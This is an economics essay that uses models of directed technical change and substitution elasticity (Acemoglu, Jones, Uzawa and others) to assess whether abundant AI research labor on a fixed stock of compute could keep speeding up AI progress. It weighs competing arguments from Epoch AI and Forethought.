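Developing methods also takes labor and compute, which further complicates the argument. Acemoglu measures the cost of invention in units of final output, and notes that his main results would still hold with a different mix of inputs as long as both kinds of technology needed the same mix. In AI, they may need different mixes. Showing that a small run predicts a large one eventually requires large runs, whereas people can write and test many tools for researchers with little compute. If compute-saving methods take a lot of compute to develop, cheap labor lowers the cost of developing them less than it lowers the cost of developing tools for researchers.

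### What holds when one agent chooses everything

Acemoglu's 2007 paper compares economies that differ in who chooses the technology. In one, each firm chooses its own technology along with its inputs. In the others, a public research firm, a monopolist or several competing companies supply the technology. A laboratory that develops its own methods is most like the firm that chooses its own technology.

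Weak absolute bias holds for such a firm. When an input becomes more abundant, the change in technology that follows raises that input's marginal product, compared with what it would have been at the same input quantities under the old technology. The proof is short for a single technology choice θ (theta). If F is output minus the cost of technology, the effect of the induced change on labor's marginal product is

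−(∂MP_L/∂θ)² / (∂²F/∂θ²)

The numerator is a square, and the denominator is negative because the laboratory has already chosen the best θ. With the minus sign in front, the result is positive, or zero if θ has no effect on labor's marginal product. If a higher θ makes an extra researcher more useful, extra researchers also make a higher θ more worthwhile, so the laboratory raises θ and labor's marginal product rises. If a higher θ makes an extra researcher less useful, the laboratory lowers θ, which also raises labor's marginal product.

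However, the theorem covers only small changes in supply, and AI could multiply research labor many times over. In one of Acemoglu's examples, a fivefold increase in an input leads to a technology that would have raised the input's marginal product at the old quantity but lowers it at the new one. The guarantee extends to large changes if a higher θ raises the input's marginal product at every quantity and, when the technology has several parts, those parts reinforce each other. It is hard to know whether research methods meet these conditions when the number of researchers goes from thousands to millions.

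Relative bias is more relevant to the choice of research methods because it compares labor with compute, but the result needs stronger assumptions. Acemoglu proves it for economies in which others supply the technology. His proof starts from choosing the technology that maximizes output minus cost for given amounts of the inputs, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips faces the same kind of problem. The result should therefore carry over if one kind of technology augments labor and the other augments compute.

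Without that restriction, abundant labor can lead to methods that favor compute. If we use labor (L) and compute (K) as the inputs in another of his examples, output is L × θ + K × θ². Let the cost of technology θ be 2θ², and let K = 1. With two units of labor, the best θ is 1, and both inputs have a marginal product of 1. With four units, the best θ is 2, which doubles the marginal product of labor and quadruples that of compute.

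Something similar could happen in AI research. Suppose a laboratory uses its new supply of labor to build a system that designs, launches and interprets large experiments automatically. An hour of analysis becomes more useful, but a chip-hour might become more useful still, and the laboratory would then want to shift spending toward chips. Acemoglu stresses that bias against the abundant input is still not the normal outcome, but such cases show that the prediction depends on what kinds of methods are available to invent. He mentions changes in how a whole production process is organized as a case where the simple form may not fit, and automating research could well be such a change.

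Strong absolute bias does not carry over to the self-sufficient firm. Under strong absolute bias, technology responds so much to an increase in an input's supply that the input's price rises, so demand for it slopes upward. In one of Acemoglu's examples, output is 4√L + L × θ and technology costs θ²/2. A separate developer that chooses θ to maximize output minus this cost sets θ equal to L. Raising L from 4 to 9 then raises the marginal product of labor from 5 to about 9.7.

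A laboratory that chose both L and θ could not be in equilibrium at the starting point. At a price of 5 per unit of labor, it would lose 4 with both at 4 and gain 7.5 with both at 9, so it would expand. The separate firms don't change their choices because neither gains by changing alone. An ordinary firm's demand curve for an input never slopes upward, so the same is true of a laboratory that develops its own methods.

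Laboratories use software and published methods from outside, so industry-wide demand for AI labor could in principle slope upward. In Acemoglu's model, however, demand for labor relative to compute slopes upward only if σ is greater than 2 + δ, and most values of σ in the debate about AI research are below one.

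## Why substitution is easier in the long run than in the short run

Suppose a laboratory knows two ways to reach a finding. Its usual method is to try many variants, which takes 10 chip-hours of experiments and 1 hour of labor. A more careful method, in which researchers plan each run and check the code before launch, takes 4 chip-hours and 5 hours of labor. Each method uses chips and labor in fixed proportions, so its elasticity of substitution is zero. When a chip-hour costs $2 and an hour of labor costs $10, a finding costs $30 with the usual method and $58 with the careful one. If labor falls to $1 an hour, a finding costs $21 with the usual method and $13 with the careful one.

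A laboratory that can't change its method will keep using one hour of labor for every 10 chip-hours, however cheap labor gets. One that can change will switch to the careful method and use 12.5 times as much labor per chip-hour. Over this range of prices, the laboratory that switches behaves as if σ were about 1.1, although σ is zero within each method.

This is an instance of the Le Chatelier principle, a name that the economist Paul Samuelson borrowed from chemistry. A firm that can adjust more things responds more strongly to a change in prices. Let c be the lowest cost of a finding with the present method, and C the lowest cost when the laboratory can also choose its method. At today's prices the two are equal, provided the laboratory has already picked the best method. At any other prices C is equal or lower, because the laboratory can always keep its present method. On a graph of cost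 against the wage, the curve for C therefore touches the curve for c at today's wage and lies on or below it everywhere else, so it is at least as sharply curved at that point. The slope of each curve is the amount of labor the laboratory uses per finding, so a sharper curve means that labor use changes faster with the wage. With two inputs and constant returns to scale, this implies that σ is at least as large as it is with the method fixed.

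The guarantee holds for small price changes when the same decision-maker picks both the methods and the quantities. It does not determine how much larger the long-run σ is, which depends on what other methods exist or remain to be found.

### When inventors respond to profit

In Acemoglu's model, the ratio of labor tools to compute tools, N_L/N_K, settles in proportion to (L/K)^(σ − 1) if a new tool always costs the same. For any given set of tools, the relative marginal product of labor is

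MP_L/MP_K ∝ (N_L/N_K)^((σ − 1)/σ) × (L/K)^(−1/σ)

Substituting the adjusted tools into this expression leaves

MP_L/MP_K ∝ (L/K)^(σ − 2)

With fixed tools the exponent on L/K was −1/σ. Setting −1/σ_long equal to σ − 2 gives the long-run elasticity:

σ_long = 1/(2 − σ)

When σ is below 2, the long-run elasticity of substitution minus the short-run elasticity is (1 − σ)²/(2 − σ), which is zero when σ is one and positive otherwise.

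| σ with fixed tools | Long-run σ | Rise in L/K if labor becomes 100 times cheaper, short run | The same, long run | Ceiling, short run | Ceiling, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 10-fold | 22-fold | 2 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 25-fold | 35-fold | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold | none | none |

If σ is below one in the short run, its long-run value, 1/(2 − σ), is also below one, so complements remain complements. A laboratory with no short-run substitution would reach a long-run σ of only 0.5. In this model, new tools therefore raise the ceiling on research effort but don't remove it.

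With equal weights on labor and compute, the ceiling exactly doubles for any σ below one. This is because inventors start by dividing their effort equally between tools for labor and tools for compute. When labor becomes limitless, they can put all their effort into tools for compute and make twice as many. The doubling assumes a fixed total stock of tools, and the ceiling can rise further as the stock grows.

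### A frontier of methods

A laboratory that develops its own methods faces a similar trade-off. Some methods get a lot out of each chip-hour but use labor wastefully, and others do the reverse. One convenient way to write the frontier is

a_K^ω + a_L^ω = 2

where a_K and a_L are the productivities of compute and labor. The present method is at a_K = a_L = 1, and ω (omega) is a positive number that determines how much compute productivity the laboratory can gain by giving up labor productivity. Growiec (2006), in *A New Class of Production Functions*, traces this type of frontier to the economists Francesco Caselli and Wilbur John Coleman, who used it to compare technologies across countries.

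For any K and L, the laboratory chooses the point on the frontier that makes research effort as high as possible. At the best point, a small move along the frontier gains nothing. For a CES function with equal weights and complementary inputs, this requires

(a_K/a_L)^(ω + |ρ|) = (L/K)^|ρ|

More labor per unit of compute therefore leads to methods with a higher a_K. Solving this together with the frontier and putting the results back into the formula for effort gives another CES function with equal weights. Its exponent satisfies

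1/|ρ_long| = 1/|ρ_short| + 1/ω

If ρ = −0.4, which matches the manufacturing estimate of σ = 0.71, and ω = 0.4, the right-hand side is 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. Then ρ_long is −0.2 and σ rises to 0.83. The ceiling, 2^(1/|ρ|), rises from 5.7 to 32.

Considering a laboratory with unlimited labor gives the same result. Labor productivity no longer matters to it, so it can let a_L fall toward zero and move to the end of the frontier, where a_K reaches its maximum of 2^(1/0.4) = 5.7. Each chip-hour then counts as 5.7 chip-hours. The ceiling rises in proportion to effective compute, so it goes from 5.7 times the starting effort to 5.7 × 5.7 = 32 times.

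A laboratory with a hundred times as much labor would change its methods only partway, choosing ones in which each chip-hour counts 2.4 times as much as before and each hour of labor only a quarter as much. Its research effort would be 6.0 times the starting level, compared with 3.9 times if it had kept its old methods. If the reorganization stopped all research for a month, the laboratory would make up the lost research in less than two months.

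Acemoglu's model fits the same formula. With a constant cost per tool, the frontier is a straight line, ω is 1, and the long-run elasticity is again 1/(2 − σ). The table compares several frontiers for a short-run ρ of −0.4.

| Methods available | Long-run σ | Effort with 10× labor | With 100× labor | With 1,000× labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present method only | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
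| Frontier with ω = 1 | 0.78 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| Frontier with ω = 0.4 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| Frontier as ω approaches zero | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | none |

The value of ω matters little for a tenfold increase in labor but a great deal for a thousandfold one. The ceilings are also lower if compute makes up more than half of costs at the start. The value of 0.4 is only an illustration. Estimating ω for AI research would require measuring how much experimental compute and labor different methods need to reach the same finding.

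### Methods that researchers find by chance

In *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, the economist Charles Jones (2003) suggested that σ between capital and labor in whole economies is below one in the short run and exactly one in the long run, the long-run value in the last row of the table. He was trying to reconcile two findings: most estimates of σ were below one, yet steady growth alongside ever cheaper equipment seemed to require a σ of one.

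He treats a production method as an idea, a recipe that suits a particular mix of inputs. If the mix changes but the recipe stays the same, the extra input adds little output. But over time, people find recipes that suit the new mix. The long-run elasticity of substitution then depends on how common such recipes are among the ideas still to be found.

In research, each method has its own a_K and a_L, and the effort it produces is the smaller of a_K × K and a_L × L. Jones assumes that discovering a method means drawing these two numbers at random from Pareto distributions, in which the chance of finding a value above x is proportional to x^(−β) for compute and x^(−α) for labor. With β = 2.5, for example, a method that is twice as productive with compute is 5.7 times as hard to find, no matter how good the known methods already are.

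To produce an effort greater than y, a method needs a_K above y/K and a_L above y/L. If the two numbers are independent, the chance of finding such a method is the product of the separate chances:

Prob(effort > y) ∝ (K/y)^β × (L/y)^α = K^β × L^α × y^(−(α + β))

The best of N methods therefore gives an expected effort proportional to

(N × K^β × L^α)^(1/(α + β))

This is a Cobb–Douglas function, so σ is one and there is no ceiling, even though each individual method allows no substitution. If α and β are equal, a hundred times as much labor raises effort tenfold with compute fixed. The result depends on the Pareto distribution. Doubling labor halves the productivity required of each hour, which under that distribution always makes 2^α times as many methods good enough, however scarce compute is.

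Jones checked the result in simulations. With 300 random methods, α = 4 and β = 2, the best ones traced a line with a slope of 0.336, close to the predicted one third. He also simulated 100 years of an economy that discovered nearly a million methods, with some substitution allowed within each. Growth averaged 1.92 percent a year, compared with 2 percent in theory. In theory, capital's share of income had no lasting trend, but in the simulation it jumped whenever the economy adopted a new method and then slowly declined.

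Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, distinguishes local from global substitution rather than short-run from long-run. "Local" refers to what a firm can do with one method, and "global" to what it can do with the best of all known methods. A laboratory could in principle switch to a known method at once, so substitution takes time only because the laboratory has to discover methods and put them into use. Jones also assumes that the search for methods is undirected. In Hicks and Acemoglu, scarce compute would lead researchers to look for compute-saving methods. In Jones, researchers find methods of all kinds, and the laboratory chooses those that suit its inputs.

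Research effort can keep rising with labor only if the laboratory keeps finding new methods. Suppose α = β = 2.5, the lowest possible productivity of each input is 1, and the laboratory knows a million methods. If it starts with equal amounts of labor and compute and only labor grows, research effort will rise about 16-fold by the time labor has grown about 250-fold. By then the laboratory is using the known method that gets the most out of a chip-hour, and more labor adds nothing. To extend the range of useful labor tenfold, it would need to know about 316 times as many methods. An elasticity of one therefore holds only while the laboratory keeps finding methods very rapidly, and that search may itself need compute.

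### How the available methods change the answer

The elasticity of one also follows without any random draws. It is enough that the frontier is log-linear, meaning that each additional 1 percent of compute productivity costs the same percentage of labor productivity all along it. León-Ledesma and Satchi (2018), in *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, give a formula that covers other shapes too:

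σ_long = σ_short + (1 − σ_short)²/(1 − σ_short − κ)

Here κ (kappa) measures the curvature of the frontier on a logarithmic scale. If κ is negative, each further percent of compute productivity requires giving up more labor productivity than the last, and the long-run σ is below one. On the frontier with ω = 0.4, for example, κ = −0.4. If κ is zero, the long-run σ is one regardless of the short-run σ.

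Firms in León-Ledesma and Satchi's model can choose any method on the frontier, but changing methods temporarily reduces their output. The loss rises more than in proportion to the size of the change, so firms spread a large change over several periods. León-Ledesma and Satchi give the example of customer support, where a company that moves from telephones to the web has to rearrange both its equipment and its staff. A laboratory would have to rewrite its training code and rebuild its evaluations. The short-run σ applies before the laboratory changes its methods, and the long-run σ applies once it has finished. In between, it has only partly responded to cheap labor and may also be losing output because of the change.

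Growiec objects to a different part of Jones's argument, the assumption that a method's productivity with labor is unrelated to its productivity with capital. He points out that Jones gives no reason for this. When Growiec allows the two to be related, the long-run elasticity falls below one if methods that are more productive with one input also tend to be more productive with the other, and rises above one if they tend to be less productive with the other.

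Even a weak relation between the two productivities can have a large effect. With α = β = 5, the value in one of Growiec's illustrations, his formula reproduces the frontier with ω = 0.4 when the relation would hardly show up in data. Of two methods picked at random, the one that is better with labor would also be better with compute 52 percent of the time, instead of the 50 percent expected if the productivities were unrelated. That is enough to lower the long-run σ from 1 to 0.83 and restore a ceiling of 32.

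This kind of relation is plausible in AI research because some habits, such as keeping good records of experiments, save both staff time and chip-hours. Other methods use more of one input to save the other. For example, checking code by hand takes staff time but avoids failed runs. Nobody knows which type is more common among undiscovered methods.

Long-run substitution also depends on how rare extreme methods are. León-Ledesma and Satchi note that Growiec later replaced the Pareto distribution with the Weibull distribution, in which very high values are rarer, and obtained a CES function in the long run. If the two productivities are independent and follow Weibull distributions with the same shape parameter ω, the frontier has exactly the form a_K^ω + a_L^ω = constant. So if methods that save enormous amounts of compute are rarer than Jones assumes, complements can stay complements even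 in the long run.

### The dispute over AI research

The argument about AI began with an estimate from manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* considers whether AI systems could keep improving their own software on a fixed stock of chips. It argues that progress probably needs both researchers and experiments. It notes that, of the fields it compares, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. For the elasticity, it uses Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's estimate of σ between labor and capital in American manufacturing, which is 0.7. It concludes that with a value like that, this self-improvement would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold.

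As further evidence, Epoch AI observes that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research, with only marginal effects on its pace. It concedes that this is evidence more about whether tasks within research can substitute for each other than about whether researchers and experiments can. It also says that there is no good estimate of σ for AI research and that σ could be one or higher.

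Forethought replied in April 2025 with an essay by Tom Davidson. The essay converts estimates of ρ into maximum speeds of software progress, relative to today's, for a laboratory with fixed compute and unlimited labor. It puts economic estimates of ρ between −1.2 and −0.15. The second column of the table below gives Forethought's speeds for fixed methods, including the speed for ρ = −0.4, which Forethought rounds to 6. The last two columns apply the frontier formula to these speeds.

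| Short-run ρ | Maximum speed with fixed methods | After adaptation, ω = 1 | After adaptation, ω = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 8 | 23 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 11 | 32 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 64 | 181 |
| −0.15 | 102 | 203 | 575 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 5,793 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Forethought finds it implausible that unlimited labor would speed up AI research less than tenfold. With that much labor, researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and make every piece of software faster. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, so Forethought expects estimates from manufacturing to overstate the compute bottleneck.

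Forethought's argument about the long run relies on Jones. A sudden influx of millions of AI researchers might at first speed up progress only a little, because the laboratory would still be using methods developed when it had more compute per researcher. Once it had reorganized its research around abundant labor, ρ would be close to zero and the hard ceiling would disappear. Such a reorganization might take years or decades in other industries, but Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could complete it in "days or weeks".

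Some of the essay's arguments overlap. Smaller experiments and early stopping are changes of method, so if they are evidence against a low maximum speed, they are evidence about the long run. In AI research, they would be part of the kind of adjustment Jones describes, so a reader who raised ρ once for Jones's hypothesis and again because low maximum speeds seem implausible would count some of the same gains twice. The same applies to the essay's suggestion that there are several routes to better AI and a laboratory needs only one of them to work, because choosing the best of several routes is another case of the Le Chatelier principle. Having that choice removes the ceiling only if at least one route has no ceiling.

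The essay also argues that estimates from manufacturing compare different numbers of workers, not workers of different ability. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best instead of its median employee. With fixed methods and ρ = −0.4, even infinitely productive labor could make progress only 5.7 times as fast. If the guess is right, either ρ is higher than in manufacturing or the best researchers get more out of each chip-hour, which again means better methods. But the guess comes from only eight people, none of whom has seen such a situation.

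### What each side has to assume

Epoch AI's conclusion holds only if researchers and experiments combine in roughly the way workers and machines do, the estimate still applies when labor grows a thousandfold, and new methods help only modestly or arrive late. It can hold even if research methods adapt somewhat. Under Acemoglu's formula, a short-run σ of 0.7 becomes 0.77 and the maximum speed rises from 5 to 10, which is still a tight limit. With ω = 0.4 the limit is much higher, and with Jones's independent Pareto draws there is no limit as long as discovery keeps up.

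Forethought's argument requires that methods using far less compute than today's exist and are common enough for AI researchers to keep finding them. Jones offers a reason to expect a σ of one in an economy that grows steadily for a century, but his model doesn't address whether the same distribution describes ways of doing machine learning research. Forethought doesn't fully adopt his result. It uses a range of −0.2 to 0 for ρ because it considers the value of 0 assumed in an earlier report it published probably a bit too high.

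With a thousand times as much labor, a laboratory at the upper end of that range would already be working three times as fast as one at the lower end, although the essay plays down the difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold.

The claim about days or weeks is harder to defend than the claim about the elasticity. AI researchers that think quickly could rewrite a laboratory's code in a few days, but they couldn't make a training run finish much sooner. A new method is only useful if its results can be trusted, and checking them can take a long time. The Olmo 3 team needed about 56 days to train its main model. To check whether a test that uses little compute predicts what happens in a run that long, a laboratory has to wait for such a run to finish, unless it can use records of earlier ones. Those records may be enough to check many prediction methods, but not methods for kinds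 of model that nobody has trained yet.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post by a team from the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the largest past algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply scale them up from smaller versions. The finding is about compute-saving algorithms rather than research methods, and it describes how people worked when labor was scarce. It is still some evidence against a quick reorganization, because a laboratory that switched to small experiments would have missed the value of those advances until it found a better way to predict large-scale results from small ones.

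Laboratories are therefore most likely to reorganize quickly around changes they can easily check, such as catching bugs before launch, reusing old results and stopping hopeless runs. Other changes would come more slowly. Research might speed up in steps, with a small gain when AI labor first becomes abundant and larger ones as each new method proves reliable. Cunningham and colleagues note that an acceleration need not last, because the elasticities behind it can change as bottlenecks grow. Adaptation has the opposite effect, so an early slowdown wouldn't prove that the limit was permanent.

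Formal models of AI progress often leave out the difference between short-run and long-run substitution. Tadepalli holds the elasticity between research tasks fixed and excludes experimental compute, leaving its allocation to later work. In his simulations, self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent of cases. It depends on two conditions, how quickly AI takes over more tasks and how efficiently it does them. A higher long-run elasticity would make the first easier to meet, but the second doesn't depend on the elasticity and is the tighter constraint in 80 percent of cases. Much of the uncertainty about AI progress would therefore remain even if the question of substitution were settled.

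*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the existing data weak and recommends targeted experiments as more promising than reanalysis. To learn about the long-run elasticity, an experiment would have to give a team much more AI labor on a fixed compute budget and run for months, since a short trial would mainly measure the methods the team started with.

### What it would take to exceed one

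With a long-run elasticity above one, labor alone could raise research effort without limit, and faster than in Jones's case. In Acemoglu's model, the long-run elasticity exceeds one only if labor and compute are already substitutes in the short run, as in the table's step from 1.5 to 2. Whitfill and Wu estimate elasticities both above and below one for AI laboratories, depending on whether they count all experiments or only those near the scale of the largest models, so it is uncertain whether this condition holds.

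If the inputs start as complements, each further percent of compute productivity along the frontier must require giving up less labor productivity than the one before. This corresponds to a positive κ in León-Ledesma and Satchi's formula. With a short-run σ of 0.71, a κ of 0.15 gives a long-run σ of about 1.3. The formula stops applying when κ reaches 0.29, because the laboratory would then do best by moving to one extreme of the frontier and staying there.

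A theory of deep learning might have this effect. The first steps would take an enormous amount of thought and replace few experiments, but each result could make the next prediction easier to derive, until researchers could work out most outcomes without running an experiment. In Growiec's version, an elasticity above one comes from methods that are good with one input and bad with the other, but he found that this limits progress in methods. The frontier eventually stops moving outward, and any further gain in compute productivity reduces labor productivity.

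Runs to confirm findings would set a stricter limit. If every finding eventually has to pass a test that uses some minimum amount of compute, a fixed stock of chips can produce only a limited number of findings a year. The elasticity of substitution might be above one while the laboratory was eliminating wasteful experiments, but would have to fall below one as compute per finding approached that minimum.

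## Which input technical progress must favor when the other can be multiplied

As long as labor and compute remain complements after research methods adapt, more AI labor can speed up research only up to a ceiling. To get past it, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to get more research out of each chip-hour. The required increase follows from a theorem about machines and workers that the economist Hirofumi Uzawa published in 1961.

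### Uzawa's theorem

In Uzawa's setting, K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is the number of workers. An economy produces output Y = F(K, L, t), where t stands for time because technology improves. The function has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output. People consume C and invest the rest, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year:

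dK/dt = Y − C − δK

The workforce grows at a rate n, whatever happens to output. Suppose that Y, C and K all grow at constant rates, with output growing at g. The theorem states that along this path

F(K, L, t) = G(K, e^((g − n)t) × L)

where G is the production function at the start. Progress then has the same effect as adding workers, and the productivity of capital stays the same. If output grows by 3 percent a year and the workforce by 1 percent, each worker counts as about 2 percent more workers every year, while a machine still counts as one machine.

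Schlicht (2006), in *A Variant of Uzawa's Theorem*, gives a short proof that needs no assumptions about how much people save or what workers and machines earn. If capital grows at a constant rate k, then dK/dt = kK, and dividing the investment equation by K gives

Y/K − C/K = k + δ

The right-hand side is constant. The left-hand side is the difference between two ratios that each grow or shrink at a constant rate. As long as the economy invests something, this difference can stay constant only if neither ratio changes. Capital therefore grows as fast as output (k = g).

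The rest follows from constant returns. By time t, output is e^(gt) times its starting level. With the original technology, producing that much would take e^(gt) times the original amount of both inputs:

Y_t = e^(gt) × G(K_0, L_0) = G(e^(gt) × K_0, e^(gt) × L_0) = G(K_t, e^((g − n)t) × L_t)

Capital has grown by exactly the required factor, but the workforce has grown only by e^(nt), so technical progress has to make up the shortfall in labor.

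Jones and Scrimgeour reported in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem* (2004) that they could find no clear statement and proof of the theorem in the literature, although Uzawa had done most of the work on it. Their version adds the condition that capital and labor each receive a constant, positive share of income. They adopted Schlicht's proof in *A New Proof of Uzawa's Steady-State Growth Theorem* (2008).

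The theorem places no real restriction on progress if σ is one, the value that Jones expects in the long run. With a Cobb–Douglas function and equal weights, doubling the productivity of capital has the same effect as doubling the productivity of labor, so any progress can count as labor-augmenting.

### Why firms would choose that direction

Acemoglu (2003), in *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change*, uses the pursuit of profit to explain why inventors would concentrate on labor, something Uzawa's theorem doesn't explain. In his model, scientists invent new goods, some made by workers and others by capital. The N_L existing goods made by workers share the workforce, so a new one earns a profit proportional to wL/N_L, where w is the wage. A new good made by capital earns a profit proportional to rK/N_K, where r is the rental price of capital.

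Inventions also build on earlier inventions of the same kind, so a scientist with twice as many worker-made goods to learn from invents new ones twice as fast. The reward for a scientist's time is therefore proportional to N_L × (wL/N_L) = wL, the total income of labor, for inventing worker-made goods, and to rK, the total income of capital, for inventing capital-made ones.

If labor and capital are complements, an input's share of income falls as it becomes more plentiful. Investment keeps making capital more plentiful without research, so scientists shift their attention to labor. In Acemoglu's model, either investment or invention can raise production of the goods that capital makes, but only invention can raise production of the goods that workers make. In the long run, scientists do just enough work on capital to replace inventions that become obsolete, and all net progress augments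 labor.

As in Drandakis and Phelps's version of Kennedy's theory, an economy close to this path moves toward it when σ is below one and away from it when σ is above one.

The result depends heavily on how inventions build on each other. Acemoglu shows that no path of steady growth exists if every invention helps both kinds of later work equally, or if inventing uses only final output and doesn't build on past inventions. As evidence for his assumption, he cites studies in which patents tended to cite earlier patents from the same industry. But he notes that the data don't show which input an invention was meant to improve.

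### When labor is the input that multiplies

The same reasoning works with the roles reversed. Li and Huang (2016), in *A variant of Uzawa's steady-state theorem in a Malthusian model*, apply it to preindustrial farming, where population grows faster when income per person is higher. Steady population growth requires constant income per person, so the population has to grow as fast as output. The supply of land doesn't respond to output, so steady growth requires progress that augments land. Li and Huang conclude more generally that progress cannot augment an input that accumulates and follows the trend of output.

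Over a few months, AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips resemble the farming population, and experimental compute resembles the land. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fully automated laboratory has

L = A × K_inf/c

A lab can run A × K_inf / c AI researchers, where A is the quality of its algorithms, K_inf is its inference compute, and c is the compute needed to run one researcher when A = 1. Doubling A doubles the number of researchers.

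In the simplest case, algorithms improve in proportion to research effort, so dA/dt = θF. If A grows at a constant rate g, then dA/dt also grows at g, and so do L and research effort. Experimental compute K stays fixed. The second half of Schlicht's proof then gives

F_t = F(e^(gt) × K, L_t)

where the function on the right is the one in use at the start. Each chip-hour of experiments has to become more productive at the rate g, and AI labor needs no progress beyond the growth in its numbers.

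The growth in the number of AI researchers is itself a result of technical progress, whereas machines in Uzawa's economy accumulate through saving. Steady growth therefore requires equal progress per chip in both uses. A chip that runs AI researchers has to support more of them, and a chip that runs experiments has to yield more information.

The table shows what happens if AI labor grows tenfold a year and σ is 0.7, with equal weights on labor and compute at the start.

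| Year | AI labor | Effort if compute productivity stays the same | If it triples each year | If it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 3.7 | 22 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 87 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 4.8 | 309 | 10,000 |
| Long run | no limit | at most 5.0 | triples each year | grows tenfold each year |

Without progress in compute productivity, a laboratory with a thousand times as much labor would get only 0.05 percent more effort from another 1 percent of labor. Better AI researchers would not help much either. If each hour of AI labor also became ten times as productive every year, effort in year 2 would be 4.8 instead of 3.7, but its ceiling would still be 5.0.

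If compute productivity didn't change, AI labor wouldn't keep growing tenfold a year, because it depends on the algorithms that the research produces. If dA/dt = θF and F has reached its ceiling, A rises by the same amount every month, and each doubling of AI labor takes twice as long as the last.

The productivity of compute must grow faster if discoveries become harder to find or researchers duplicate each other's work. In Whitfill and Wu's full equation for progress, dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ, steady growth of A at rate g requires effort, F, to grow at (1 − φ)g/λ. With φ = 0 and λ = 0.5, a tenfold yearly improvement in algorithms would require a hundredfold yearly rise in effort. Compute would have to become a hundred times as productive each year, while labor would have to become ten times as productive in addition to growing in numbers.

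The profit motive may not direct enough progress toward compute. If a new tool always costs the same to develop, a tenfold increase in labor at σ = 0.7 raises the productivity of compute relative to labor by a factor of only 10^0.3, or about two. Progress in Acemoglu's 2003 model corrects the imbalance more strongly, but the model applies here only if better ways of running experiments make further ones easier to discover. That may be true of some methods, since a record of past runs helps researchers predict the results of new ones. Even then, researchers might not find improvements as fast as labor grows.

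### Steady growth may not happen

The theorem describes what steady growth would require, and a laboratory that does not meet this requirement slows down. Schlicht calls steady growth "highly singular" and therefore highly improbable. He also doubts explanations like Kennedy's, which need an innovation frontier that stays the same for decades. León-Ledesma and Satchi likewise find it hard to explain in theory why all lasting progress should augment labor.

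Economists assume steady growth anyway because it roughly fits the long-run data. Acemoglu shows that labor's share of income in the United States and France had no lasting trend over about 80 years, despite large swings lasting a decade or two. There is no comparable record for AI research, where automated labor has been a large expense for less than a year.

A laboratory can benefit from AI labor without meeting the requirement. In the table, a hundredfold increase in labor makes research 3.7 times as fast with no progress on the compute side. If compute productivity grew faster than labor, labor would become the bottleneck and research would eventually grow only as fast as labor. Jones notes the equivalent case for a whole economy, in which growth becomes steady while capital's share of income shrinks toward zero.

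Over several years, the stock of chips also grows as AI companies invest their revenue. If some research tasks still need people, and skilled people are hard to find, human researchers become the fixed input. This is close to Uzawa's original case, so steady growth requires progress that makes each human researcher more productive.

If AI does all the labor, adding chips increases labor and compute in proportion, so research effort can grow as fast as the stock of chips without better methods. Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a laboratory whose AI labor grew tenfold a year would need its compute productivity to rise about threefold a year for its research to keep pace with its labor. Its stock of chips would less than double in six months, so the fixed-chip case is most useful for short periods.

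### Whether better algorithms are enough

Forethought's argument that more efficient algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips implies that compute-augmenting progress comes automatically. If a_K, the productivity of experimental compute, rises in proportion to A, then constant returns give

F(A × K, A × K_inf/c) = A × F(K, K_inf/c)

Research effort grows as fast as the algorithms improve, with no ceiling at any value of σ. Progress keeps accelerating if φ + λ > 1. Whitfill and Wu derive this condition for the case where labor and compute are substitutes, and they consider it possible. If the two are complements and there is no compute-augmenting progress, the condition is φ > 1. They find this fairly implausible because even a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

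Skeptics reply that experiments have to grow with the largest models. Better algorithms therefore add nothing to a_K in Whitfill and Wu's version with near-frontier experiments, which is the version for which they estimate that labor and experiments are complements.

Suppose a_K rises in proportion to A^η, where η (eta) is one if Forethought is right, zero if the skeptics are, and in between for intermediate cases. When labor and compute are complements, effort eventually grows in proportion to A^η, and progress keeps accelerating only if φ + ηλ is greater than one. With made-up values of φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, η would have to be above about 0.71.

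Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress of 2.5 times a year for the largest models and 1.5 times at small scale, which give a rough idea of η. If the number of AI researchers grew 2.5-fold a year while small experiments became only 1.5 times as efficient, η would be about 0.44. This is only an illustration, because both estimates are about training models rather than running them. But η could well be below one, since some improvements let a finished model run on less compute without reducing the compute needed to train it, which multiplies AI researchers but does little for training experiments.

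The value of η also depends on how a laboratory uses the compute it saves. If it keeps its models at their current capability, it can run more experiments as its algorithms improve. Those experiments could still show how to run AI researchers on less compute, and the supply of AI labor would keep growing, but the researchers would get no smarter.

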